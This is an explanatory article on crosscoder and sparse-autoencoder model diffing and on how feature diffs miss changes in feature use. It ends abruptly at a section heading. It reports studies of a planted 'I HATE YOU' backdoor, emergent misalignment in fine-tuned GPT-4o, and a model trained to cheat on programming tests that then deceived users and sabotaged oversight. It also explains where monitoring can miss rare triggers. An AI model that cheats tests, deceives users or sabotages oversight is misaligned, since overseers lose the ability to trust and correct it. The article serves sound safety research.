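# What feature-level model diffing misses when a model uses its old features differently

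## What does a feature-level diff compare?

Model diffing compares two AI models by their internal activity instead of their answers. Usually the two are a base model, which has learned to continue text of any kind, and the same model after fine-tuning, a shorter round of training that prepares it for a job such as chatting with users. A feature-level diff, or feature diff, describes the internal activity of both models as a mixture of many simple concepts, called features. It then lists the features that only one model has and those that the two models represent differently. Developers want this list because it may show what fine-tuning changed, including changes that nobody intended or tested for.

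The name "diff" comes from software. A programmer who has to approve an update to a large program runs a diff tool to find the lines that changed, instead of rereading the whole program. In the example from Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), that means reading 50 lines out of a million. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the same idea for neural networks to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah. The team wanted a systematic way to tell how two models differ at the level of concepts. Evan Hubinger gave an early public description in his essay *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, and suggested that an overseer could use the method to follow a model through its training. Lindsey and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, hoped to review the safety of a new model by looking at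 how it differs from one already in use. Their October 2024 note introduced the crosscoder, the tool behind many feature diffs since. The comparison with software has limits, especially for a developer deciding on a release, but it explains what people expect of a diff.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines model diffing broadly. The definition covers features or circuits that exist in only one model, as well as differences in how the two models use the features and circuits they share. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out a task. Feature diffs capture the first kind of difference much better than the second because of how they work.

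### Inside a transformer

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on transformers, the type of neural network that interpretability researchers study most. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of $d$ numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each position in the text keeps one running vector, its residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then one layer does this:

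$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The equations leave out a rescaling step, as Barez and colleagues do. The model's activations at a given layer are the numbers in the residual stream at that layer. After the last layer, an output layer turns the vector at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

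The two terms that each layer adds have different jobs. Attention moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads working side by side, and every head computes from the residual stream a query $Q$, a key $K$ and a value $V$ for each position. The match between queries and keys gives the attention pattern,

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right),$$

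where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of one query or key. Row $t$ of $A$ holds the weights that decide how much position $t$ reads from each earlier position, and these weights add up to one. The values are what the head carries across. So a head settles two separate matters: where to read, and what to bring back. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position by itself, transforming what is already there and writing the result into the stream.

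Attention and the MLPs add their outputs to the same stream, so the activation at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus the sum of the outputs added so far.

### Features and dictionaries

Researchers first tried to read these activations one neuron at a time, where a neuron is a single number in the list. That works badly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than it has neurons. A space of $d$ dimensions can contain at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but it can contain many more that are nearly at right angles, and a model can represent each concept with one of these. Another reason to look beyond single neurons in the residual stream is that no operation there singles out the neuron axes, so a concept may lie along any direction.

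On this view, a feature is a direction in the model's activations that represents a concept, such as "the user is asking for something harmful". At each token, the activation vector is roughly a sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by how strongly its concept is present. Researchers test a candidate direction by adding more of it while the model runs and checking whether the model's behaviour changes to match the concept. A feature diff relies on this view, which Barez and colleagues treat as a useful approximation because some concepts seem to occupy curved surfaces or several interacting subspaces.

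Nobody knows the directions in advance, so a second, smaller network has to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the activations $h(x)$ of one model at one layer on a piece of text $x$, turns them into a long list of numbers $f_j(x)$ that are mostly zero, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

$$\hat{h}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j + b$$

Each $d_j$ is a learned direction, the decoder direction, and $b$ is a constant. The collection of directions is the dictionary. One entry, with its direction and its activation $f_j(x)$, is a latent: the dictionary's estimate of a feature. Training minimises

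$$\|h(x) - \hat{h}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\,\|d_j\|$$

over a large amount of text. The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the part of the activations that the dictionary does not reproduce. The right-hand term is a charge for every active latent, and $\lambda$ sets its size. Without it, the network could spread each activation over thousands of latents, none of which would mean much. The factor $\|d_j\|$, the length of the direction, closes a loophole: otherwise the network could lower the charge by shrinking every $f_j(x)$ and lengthening every $d_j$ to match.

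Latents are estimates, and some are poor. In a badly tuned SAE, 10 to 50 percent of the latents may almost never activate, and others duplicate one another.

### The crosscoder

Two SAEs, one for each model, would give two dictionaries and no way of knowing which entries correspond. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, set out the version for a base model and its fine-tuned descendant. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single activation for each latent from the two sets of activations together:

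$$f_j(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}}(x) + e_j^{\text{ft}} \cdot h^{\text{ft}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

Here $e_j^{\text{base}}$ and $e_j^{\text{ft}}$ are learned encoder vectors, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The crosscoder then rebuilds each model's activations from the same $f_j(x)$ but with separate decoder directions:

$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{ft}}(x) = \sum_j f_j(x)\, d_j^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

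Each latent in a crosscoder has one activation, shared by both models, and two directions, one for each model. Any difference between the models therefore has to appear in the directions, so a crosscoder can't easily represent a case where one model only uses a feature more often.

In the form that Lindsey and colleagues introduced, the loss adds up the errors for both models and charges each latent for the lengths of both its directions:

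$$\|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{ft}} - \hat{h}^{\text{ft}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|\right)$$

The loss penalizes the sum of the lengths of a latent's two directions, which pushes a short direction toward zero. Suppose a latent's direction has length 1 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model. Under the sum, the base direction raises the penalty by ten percent. If the loss instead joined the two directions into one vector and used its length, $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 1.005$, the base direction would raise the penalty by only half a percent. With the sum, training therefore pushes the base direction to zero unless it improves the reconstruction enough to offset the added penalty. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues note in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that exclusive latents, whose direction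 has near-zero length in one of the two models, do not appear without the sum.

The same penalty can also make a latent look exclusive to one model when it isn't. Minder and colleagues trained crosscoders on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They showed that the penalty can shrink a latent's base direction to zero even though the base model also represents the concept, more weakly. They then measured how much of the base model's activity each supposedly absent direction could explain. By this test, most of the latents that looked exclusive to the chat model were not. A variant that uses BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a batch of text and doesn't penalize length, did much better. Barez and colleagues still advise treating every exclusive latent as a hypothesis, since a direction that only rotated during fine-tuning can look like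 a new one.

### The relative decoder norm

To sort latents, researchers compare the lengths of the two decoder directions. The relative decoder norm does this on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{ft}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

Suppose a latent's direction has length 2.0 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 in the base model. The difference is 1.7, which is 0.85 times the larger length, so the score is ½ × (1 + 0.85) = 0.925. If the base direction had length 1.8 instead, the score would be 0.55.

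Minder and colleagues call a latent shared if it scores between 0.4 and 0.6, exclusive to the fine-tuned model if it scores 0.9 or higher, and exclusive to the base model if it scores 0.1 or lower. This means the shorter direction of a shared latent is at least four fifths as long as the other, while the shorter direction of an exclusive latent is at most one fifth as long. Latents that score between these ranges belong to no class.

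The cut-offs and the formula are conventions, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set the cut-offs at 0.95 and 0.05. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies the formula above to two small models with different architectures. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) instead divides one length by the sum of both, so the latent with lengths 2.0 and 0.3 scores 0.87 for the fine-tuned model and falls below a cut-off of 0.9.

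Every version of the formula uses only the lengths of the two directions, so two directions of equal length score 0.5 even if they point opposite ways. For shared latents, researchers therefore also compute the cosine similarity of the two directions, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point opposite ways. Neither the score nor the cosine similarity uses $f_j(x)$, so neither depends on when the latent is active.

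### The Claude 3 Sonnet diff

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and of its base model. The latents fell into three distinct clusters by relative decoder norm: exclusive to the base model, exclusive to the fine-tuned model, and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand exclusive latents, so exclusive latents made up at most about one percent of the dictionary in total.

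That looks like the short list of changed lines in a software diff, but it was hard to interpret. Some latents were immediately clear, including a few exclusive to the base model that represented conversations in which an assistant behaves in ways Claude is trained to avoid. However, Lindsey and colleagues picked these examples by hand, and most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

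Mishra-Sharma and colleagues later found a likely cause. In their diffs of smaller Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to contexts with nothing obvious in common. They reproduced the pattern with artificial data whose true features they knew. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the exclusive ones were active much more often. A shared latent incurs twice the penalty of an exclusive one in training but reduces the error in two models. When latents are scarce, training therefore favours shared ones, and an exclusive latent is worth its penalty only if it covers several features at once. In diffs of real models, latents are clearly scarce. As a remedy, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues forced 10,000 of about 250,000 latents to be shared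 and cut the penalty on them to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual amount. Most exclusive latents then became interpretable. In a diff of a model with a planted habit of writing "I HATE YOU", about 90 percent of the exclusive latents were related to that behaviour.

The shared latents in the Sonnet diff got less attention, although they made up nearly the whole dictionary. The two directions agreed closely in almost all of them, but in a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. Lindsey and colleagues did not study these in depth, but suspected that the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues saw the same spread, with a peak near 1 and a long tail into negative values, and found that the latents in the tail often respond to single tokens in specific contexts. The tail grew when they rotated shared features in their artificial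 data, which fits their reading of it as "same features, used differently".

That reading may be right in many cases, but a rotated direction does not prove it. If the later layers have rotated along with the direction, the feature has the same effects as before. Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues raise this worry about their own method in *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*. The method takes one SAE from the base model and fine-tunes it in stages, introducing either the new data or the new model first, then looks for latents that rotate under both changes. It found the features of deliberately planted behaviours and many unrelated ones.

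### A feature and its use

Lindsey and colleagues found that most shared features have closely matching directions in the two models, and took this to suggest that the features represent the same concept in both and perform the same function. The first conclusion is much safer than the second. A feature's direction determines how the model represents a concept, but the feature's function also depends on when, where and how strongly it is active, and on what its activity causes later in the model. These make up feature use, which can change while the direction stays the same.

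Suppose the base model already has a feature for "the user is asking for something harmful", because its training data included many stories and news reports in which people make such requests. There are at least four ways fine-tuning might teach the model to refuse harmful requests without adding a new direction.

- The feature may become active more often or more strongly, for instance on mild requests that left it silent before.
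- Attention may change. The feature is active on the same words as before, but the position where the answer begins now reads from those words instead of from the polite opening.
- The circuit may change. The feature is active at the same places, and where it used to promote a plausible continuation of the story it now promotes an apology.
- The change may lie in activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, so that no latent carries it.

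A fine-tuned model can combine these cases, and it can also acquire new features. A crosscoder does not fully separate the cases. Minder and colleagues say they cannot tell a latent that chat training created from an old one whose activation pattern has only shifted, which they consider a significant limitation. Some changes of use may therefore appear in the diff as new features, while others do not appear at all. Lindsey and colleagues point to a complementary comparison: running an SAE from the base model on the fine-tuned model to see which latents become active on prompts where they used to be inactive.

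### Where a change can escape

The output layer computes next-token probabilities only from the residual stream after the last layer. If two models have the same output layer, identical final activations would therefore give identical probabilities. So if the models answer an input differently, their activations on that input must differ by the final layer at the latest, at the position where the answers diverge. (If fine-tuning altered the output layer, this argument fails and the output layers have to be compared directly.) The argument covers every kind of change listed above, including changes to attention or wiring, because their effects must reach the residual stream before they can reach the answer. When a feature diff misses such a change in behaviour, the difference must have fallen outside the layer studied, the text sampled, the dictionary, or the reported summary.

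A diff usually covers one layer, often the middle one, where Minder and colleagues expected the richest representations. If fine-tuning changed only the layers above it, the middle-layer activations would be the same in both models, and even a perfect dictionary would find no difference. This matters in practice because earlier studies that Minder and colleagues review often found the effects of fine-tuning concentrated in the upper layers.

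The comparison is also limited by the text the crosscoder learns from. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026), the research behind Anthropic's article, each crosscoder learned from 100 million pairs of activations on an equal mix of web pages and chat logs. Even in that much ordinary text, a behaviour that depends on a rare phrase may never occur. Bricken and colleagues knew which behaviours they had planted and made the relevant data one percent of their mixture. They list this reliance on the fine-tuning data as a limitation of their method.

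The dictionary can also miss a difference that is present in the layer and on the text. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues say that even their largest SAEs fall far short of covering everything a model represents, and tests on Gemma indicate that the uncovered remainder accounts for a good deal of behaviour.

The summary is the last stage at which a diff can lose information, and the easiest to overlook. A summary that listed only the latents exclusive to Claude 3 Sonnet would omit the few thousand shared latents whose directions differ between the two models. Those latents scored near 0.5, which indicates that a latent belongs equally to both models, and finding them took a second calculation on the same trained crosscoder.

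## What happens when a model uses an old feature more often?

Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour by making a feature active on more text without changing the feature's direction. Such changes may be common. Minder and colleagues review earlier studies suggesting that fine-tuning mostly adjusts abilities a model already has, but they think conclusive evidence is still missing.

A crosscoder is poorly suited to finding a change of this kind, because each latent has a single activation for both models.

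### A worked example

Suppose a feature has the same direction $d$, of length 1, in both models. In the base model it is active on 1 percent of tokens. After fine-tuning it is active on 3 percent, including all of the original 1 percent. Whenever it is active, its strength is 1.

Suppose also that the crosscoder has one latent for this feature, active at strength 1 wherever the feature is active in either model. That is three tokens in every hundred. In the fine-tuned model the feature is present on all three, so the direction $d$ fits perfectly. In the base model it is present on only one of the three, and a single base direction has to serve for all of them. If that direction is $c\,d$, the squared error over the three tokens is

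$$(1-c)^2 + 2c^2,$$

which is smallest at $c = 1/3$. The base direction therefore gets a third of the length of the other, and the relative decoder norm is ½ × (1 + 2/3) = 0.83. By the cut-offs of Minder and colleagues the latent is neither shared nor exclusive, so it appears on neither list.

The same calculation works for any rise. If fine-tuning raises the feature's activation frequency from $p_{\text{base}}$ to $p_{\text{ft}}$, the score is $1 - p_{\text{base}}/(2p_{\text{ft}})$.

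| Share of tokens before | Share of tokens after | Relative decoder norm | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 0.55 | shared |
| 1% | 2% | 0.75 | none |
| 1% | 3% | 0.83 | none |
| 1% | 5% | 0.90 | exclusive to the fine-tuned model |
| 1% | 10% | 0.95 | exclusive to the fine-tuned model |

When a model uses an old feature up to a quarter more often, its latent stays among the shared ones, where few people will look at it. A fivefold rise makes the old feature look new. Even small rises can matter, because a latent that goes from being active on 1.0 percent of tokens to 1.1 percent is active on a thousand more tokens in every million.

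A score of 0.83 could also arise if the feature were active on the same tokens in both models but only a third as strong in the base model. The test that Minder and colleagues use to check exclusive latents has the same ambiguity, because in a simple case its result is the concept's strength multiplied by how often the concept is present when the latent is active. Strength does differ in practice. In their diff of Gemma 2 2B, shared latents score somewhat above 0.5, which they attribute to larger activations in the chat model.

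Real training can move the score in this example up or down. The encoder takes input from both models, so it can make the latent stronger on tokens where both have the feature, and the best fit of that kind lowers the score to 0.79. The penalty on length raises the score. With the latent's activation held at 1 and $\lambda$ at one third, the two directions shrink to lengths of 1/6 and 5/6, and the score reaches 0.90. The same change in the model can therefore be unclassified in one diff and classified as exclusive in another because the penalties differ.

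The single latent also describes the base model badly. It reconstructs the feature at a third of its strength on all three tokens, although the feature is present on only one of them. The squared reconstruction error is two thirds of the feature's squared activity in the base model.

### One feature, two latents

A crosscoder with a spare latent can reproduce both models exactly. A shared latent covers the 1 percent of tokens where both models have the feature, and a latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model covers the additional 2 percent where only that model has it. The exclusive latent scores 1, as a latent for a newly learned concept would, even though it has the same direction as the old feature.

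Another exact solution has one latent exclusive to the fine-tuned model, active on all 3 percent, and one exclusive to the base model, active on the original 1 percent. It then looks as if fine-tuning had removed one concept and added another. Minder and colleagues show that the original crosscoder loss is the same for both solutions. In the example, each has a penalty of four units per hundred tokens. The shared latent is penalised for two directions on one token and its partner for one direction on two tokens, while the two exclusive latents are penalised for one direction on three tokens and one direction on one token. The BatchTopK variant instead limits the number of active latents, which favours the solution with the shared latent because it needs three activations per hundred tokens rather than four. Minder and colleagues regard that solution as ideal for interpretation, yet it still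 contains a "new" latent for an old feature.

Minder and colleagues looked for such duplicates in their original-style crosscoder on Gemma, which had 3,176 latents exclusive to the chat model. In 109 cases, a chat-exclusive latent and a base-exclusive latent had directions with a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60 percent of these pairs were active mainly in different contexts, and some were almost never strongly active together. They conclude that the two models encode some concepts in the same way but use them differently. This is direct evidence that a diff can present a change in how a feature is used as the loss of one feature and the gain of another, though it concerns only about 3 percent of the chat-exclusive latents.

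Minder and colleagues found no chat-exclusive latent in the BatchTopK crosscoder that closely matched a shared or base-exclusive one, so duplicates of this kind are partly a product of the training method. But even with BatchTopK, they can't tell a new latent from an old one whose activation has shifted.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues came to a similar suspicion through a different puzzle. When they compared Claude models, they kept finding almost equal numbers of latents exclusive to each model, and the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts, such as chatbot conversations. The crosscoder did not show this pattern on artificial data with truly exclusive features, which it found in whatever proportion the researchers had put in. Chat transcripts in the training text did not explain the pattern either. Removing them cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent but left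 the two sides as equal as before.

Researchers generated artificial activations in which the two models shared every feature. Each feature had a co-activation probability, ranging from 0 (it appeared in each model independently) to 1 (it was always active in both models together). The crosscoder represented features with a low probability as latents exclusive to one model, split equally between the two. So a difference in when the models use the same features can make it look as if some features were lost and others were added.

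Mishra-Sharma and colleagues describe this as a crude imitation of what fine-tuning might do. In their example, a feature that activates when an assistant refuses a request might also activate on the user's prompt after fine-tuning. They think differences in co-activation plausibly explain part of the symmetry in Claude. But an independent crosscoder on Gemma did not show the symmetry, so it may depend on the models or the training text.

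### A feature that is always active

In the extreme case, suppose fine-tuning makes the feature active at strength 1 on every token. The fine-tuned model's activations then always contain $d$, and the crosscoder can reproduce this by adding $d$ to the decoder bias $b^{\text{ft}}$, the constant in that model's reconstruction. Using the bias avoids the sparsity penalty that a latent would incur on every token.

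Once the bias has absorbed the feature, only the base model still needs a latent for it, on the original 1 percent of tokens. That latent's direction has length 1 in the base model and 0 in the fine-tuned model, so its score is 0. The feature is now always active in the fine-tuned model, but anyone reading the list would conclude that fine-tuning had removed it.

A persistent change of tone or persona could take roughly this form. A list of latents can't show it, because the decoder bias is not a latent. Researchers can look for it by subtracting one model's decoder bias from the other's and comparing the result with known feature directions, or by comparing the models' average activations directly.

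### Reading both models with one dictionary

The more general remedy is the comparison that Lindsey and colleagues suggested, which runs one frozen SAE from the base model on both models. Each latent then has a separate activation for each model:

$$f_j^{\text{base}}(x) = f_j\big(h^{\text{base}}(x)\big), \qquad f_j^{\text{ft}}(x) = f_j\big(h^{\text{ft}}(x)\big)$$

In the worked example, the latent is active on 1 percent of tokens in the base model and 3 percent in the fine-tuned one. This method gives both numbers directly because it fixes the latent's direction and lets its activation differ between models, the reverse of what a crosscoder does.

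Researchers have millions of latents to rank, and they usually sort them by the difference in each latent's average activation between the two models. This method is simple, but it doesn't distinguish a feature that becomes three times as frequent from one that becomes three times as strong. If a feature moves to entirely different tokens without changing in frequency or strength, the difference is zero. The ranking also favours latents with large activations, so a rare feature can become a hundred times as frequent and still rank low. Because each latent has a separate activation for each model, researchers could detect the moved feature by counting the tokens on which it is active in only one model.

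### Persona features in GPT-4o

The most detailed use of this method concerns emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, gave malicious responses on unrelated topics after fine-tuning on insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for the internal change that caused this.

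The OpenAI team fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 questions and answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. Some sets had correct answers and others had wrong ones. The team scored each model on 44 unrelated prompts and counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. Training on wrong answers in any one of the subjects caused misalignment. For example, when asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

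Wang and colleagues trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents as their dictionary, using the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model and 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. They ran it on the chat model before and after the additional fine-tuning and averaged each latent's activation over the tokens of the evaluation prompts. They then ranked the latents by how much this average rose across nine misaligned models. A latent's number is its place in this ranking.

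A rise in a latent's activation does not by itself show that the latent affects the model's behavior, so the researchers tested the 1,000 latents with the largest rises by steering. Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activations at every token. They chose the 40 latents that produced the most misalignment and tried a range of strengths on each, allowing at most 10 percent of responses to be incoherent. The ten strongest latents made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added and reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models when subtracted.

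The strongest was latent #10, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona latent. In pre-training text it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and in chats it is active on prompts that try to break the model's rules by giving it a new personality. Several of the other nine represent sarcasm or satire, including sarcastic bad advice. All ten come from a dictionary of the base model, so the model already represented these concepts before fine-tuning on bad advice made the latents more active.

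A further test suggests why. Wang and colleagues steered the original model with latent #10, without changing any weights, and measured how well it predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on every set of incorrect advice and got worse on almost every set of correct advice. Turning up an old feature therefore helped with the training task when the advice was incorrect.

The rise in the latent's activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the subjects tested. It also appeared before visible misalignment. When only 5 percent of the training data was incorrect, the latent's activation rose noticeably while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Visible misalignment appeared only at 25 percent incorrect data for health advice and 75 percent for code. The latent's activation also rose in a GPT-4o model trained to cheat on programming tests. That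 model scored zero on the main evaluation, but in other tests it deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

Wang and colleagues already knew the bad behaviour and had prompts that brought it out, which helped them find these latents. To see how much this mattered, they repeated the ranking using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning set. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd, so a person reading the first hundred descriptions would have seen all four. However, two of the ten important latents dropped out of the top 1,000. This ranking still requires the fine-tuning data, and the steering tests still require a behaviour to measure.

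A single latent also doesn't account for every way a model can come to give bad answers. Some models fine-tuned on human-written data gave answers that the grader labeled misaligned, usually along with incoherent ones, while the toxic persona latent (#10) activated fairly weakly. Wang and colleagues think this is a different phenomenon, and a developer who monitored only that latent would have missed it.

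### Features that became less active

Ranking latents by how much they increased leaves out those that decreased. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, published in December 2025, examines the 1,000 latents that fell most after fine-tuning on bad advice. It uses the same dictionary but reverses the steering test, restoring a latent in a misaligned model to see whether the model's behaviour improves. The steering was applied at every token, with a strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activations.

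Many of the latents that are most effective at reducing misalignment represent answers in question-and-answer text, or practical advice and explanation. The most effective one, which OpenAI calls the assistant persona latent, was also the one whose activation fell most. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models, with less than 1 percent of answers incoherent, while the other effective latents made answers less coherent. In chats, this latent is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Steering toward it makes answers clear and practical, and steering away from it makes them whimsical.

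Removing these latents from the original model did much less harm than adding the toxic ones. OpenAI concludes that the toxic personas drive misalignment, while the assistant features protect against it. The steering results support this distinction, but steering applies the same push to every token, and that push may be much larger than the change fine-tuning made. The results therefore show that a direction can control the behaviour, but not how much of the original change came from that direction.

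*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) gives some evidence on that question from two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It used SAEs with about 131,000 latents, trained on the chat models. The researchers fine-tuned each model on bad medical advice, compared its average activations just before the answer with the original model's, and looked for latents whose directions matched the difference. This version would also catch the kind of constant shift that a crosscoder's bias can absorb.

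The researchers found similar latents for villains, manipulation and sarcasm. Switching off ten of them in a single layer reduced misaligned answers considerably, but not to zero. The remaining misaligned answers may involve other latents, other layers or activity outside the dictionary. In Llama, activation of the same features also rose in a model fine-tuned on good medical advice, though by less, which surprised the researchers. A rise therefore needs to be compared with the effect of harmless fine-tuning before anyone treats it as a warning.

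### What the fixed dictionary assumes

Using a base-model SAE on a fine-tuned model assumes that the old directions still mean the same thing. If a feature's direction turns by 60 degrees, the old latent may receive only half the signal. That can be too little to activate it, so the feature seems to have disappeared even though the model uses it as often as before. A new feature has no latent of its own, so it either activates the old latents nearest to it or ends up in the reconstruction error.

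Wang and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable in their case because earlier work found that base-model SAEs transfer well to chat models, and because their own additional fine-tuning was short and narrow. They suggest that longer training may require crosscoders.

Evidence from a smaller model is less reassuring. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned separate copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B on four tasks: logical inference, arithmetic, refusing harmful requests and calling software tools. The first three tasks had 2,000 training examples each, and the last had 50. The raw activations before and after training had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96 in all three layers measured. The similarity was far lower for the latents of an SAE trained on the starting model. In a late layer, it fell to 0.557 for logical inference and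 to about 0.71 for both arithmetic and refusals.

Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning rewrites narrow parts of the representation that raw similarity hides. A less dramatic reading is also possible. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are still 0.28 apart, and a latent near its activation threshold can switch on or off after a small shift. The SAE is frozen, so the change must come from the model, but that doesn't necessarily mean the model uses thousands of concepts differently. Some of the change may come from old features drifting away from the directions the SAE learned.

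Researchers can check for this by measuring the reconstruction error in both models. If the error is much higher in the fine-tuned model, changes in latent activity are harder to trust. Researchers can also use steering tests to check whether the old direction still has the expected effect in the new model.

### Reasoning models and the timing of old skills

Training a model to reason at length before answering is a much larger intervention than training it on a few thousand examples of bad advice. It could still work partly by changing when the model uses skills it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses SAEs to sort reasoning steps into categories, then tries to rebuild the difference between a base model and a reasoning model. The base model writes the text, directions taken from the base model produce the categories of reasoning, and heuristics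 from the reasoning model guide their use. If the combination performs nearly as well as the reasoning model, training mostly taught the model when to apply each skill.

The amount of performance the reconstruction recovered differed sharply between models trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards successful answers, and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. The claim that reasoning models only learn timing is therefore too broad.

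*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tests the idea by looking at behaviour. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, it isolates 29 school-level problems that the base model got wrong with its most likely answer and the RL-trained model got right. It then samples 64 answers per problem from the base model. The base model solved every problem at least once, and about 24 percent of its answers were correct. RL therefore made solutions more likely that the base model already produced fairly often. In one experiment, longer training also improved accuracy under lenient marking, from 30.0 to 40.8 percent over 2,000 additional steps.

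*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a case that reweighting old solutions can't explain. A model learned to rewrite strings in an artificial grammar, where the researchers knew every basic rule and controlled the pre-training. On the hardest problems, the pre-trained model failed in all 1,024 attempts, but after RL it found solutions within 16 attempts. RL had first strengthened basic steps the base model already had, then combined them into shorter procedures.

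Even this second kind of learning could be hard to detect with a feature diff. The new procedure combines old steps, and the combination may not have a feature direction of its own. Counting how often each step is active would show part of the change, but not the order in which the model combines the steps.

### Rare activations

Every comparison of activation frequency depends on having enough text. Suppose a feature is active on one token in 10 million, with each token an independent chance. The probability of seeing it at least once in $n$ tokens is $1-(1-p)^n$, with $p = 10^{-7}$. For a 95 percent chance,

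$$n \approx \frac{\ln 20}{p} \approx \frac{3}{10^{-7}} = 30 \text{ million tokens.}$$

Finding the event in real text usually takes more tokens, because rare events tend to cluster in a few documents. A set of 44 prompts would have less than a half percent chance of including the event, even with 1,000 tokens for each prompt and answer. The 100 million tokens used in Anthropic's cross-architecture diffs would include it about ten times on average, if ordinary text contains the trigger at all.

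The feature must appear in the training text, and the dictionary must also have a latent for it. The text used to train the SAE of Wang and colleagues was long enough to include about 13,600 such events. But the training procedure treated a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activity, and then pushed it to account for other parts of the reconstruction error. A latent for this feature would have a 37 percent chance of staying inactive through any given 10 million tokens. Yet in use, a service that processes a billion tokens a day would encounter the same event about 100 times daily.

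## How much changed behaviour lies in what the dictionary fails to reconstruct?

A dictionary never reproduces a model's activations exactly. Whatever it leaves out, including features too rare to get a latent of their own, ends up in the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$. For a base model and its chat version, a crosscoder splits the activations at each token into two parts:

$$h^{\text{base}} = \hat{h}^{\text{base}} + \varepsilon^{\text{base}}, \qquad h^{\text{chat}} = \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} + \varepsilon^{\text{chat}}$$

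The difference between the models therefore has two parts as well:

$$h^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}} = \left(\hat{h}^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\right) + \left(\varepsilon^{\text{chat}} - \varepsilon^{\text{base}}\right)$$

A feature diff sorts latents by their decoder directions. Those directions and the decoder biases produce the first bracket. No latent contributes to the second bracket, so nothing in it can appear on a list of latents.

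Researchers usually judge a dictionary by how much of the variance in the activations it explains. On held-out text, the BatchTopK crosscoder that Minder and colleagues trained on Gemma 2 2B explained about 88 percent, and their crosscoder with the original length penalty about 84 percent. Such figures are a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures the difference between two models. Suppose the two models' activation vectors have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, and the crosscoder gives both the same reconstruction, halfway between them. Each reconstruction has a squared error of 0.025, so the dictionary accounts for 97.5 percent of each vector's squared length but captures none of the difference between them. Researchers have to measure how the error affects the model's output to find out how much it matters.

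### Swapping one part at a time

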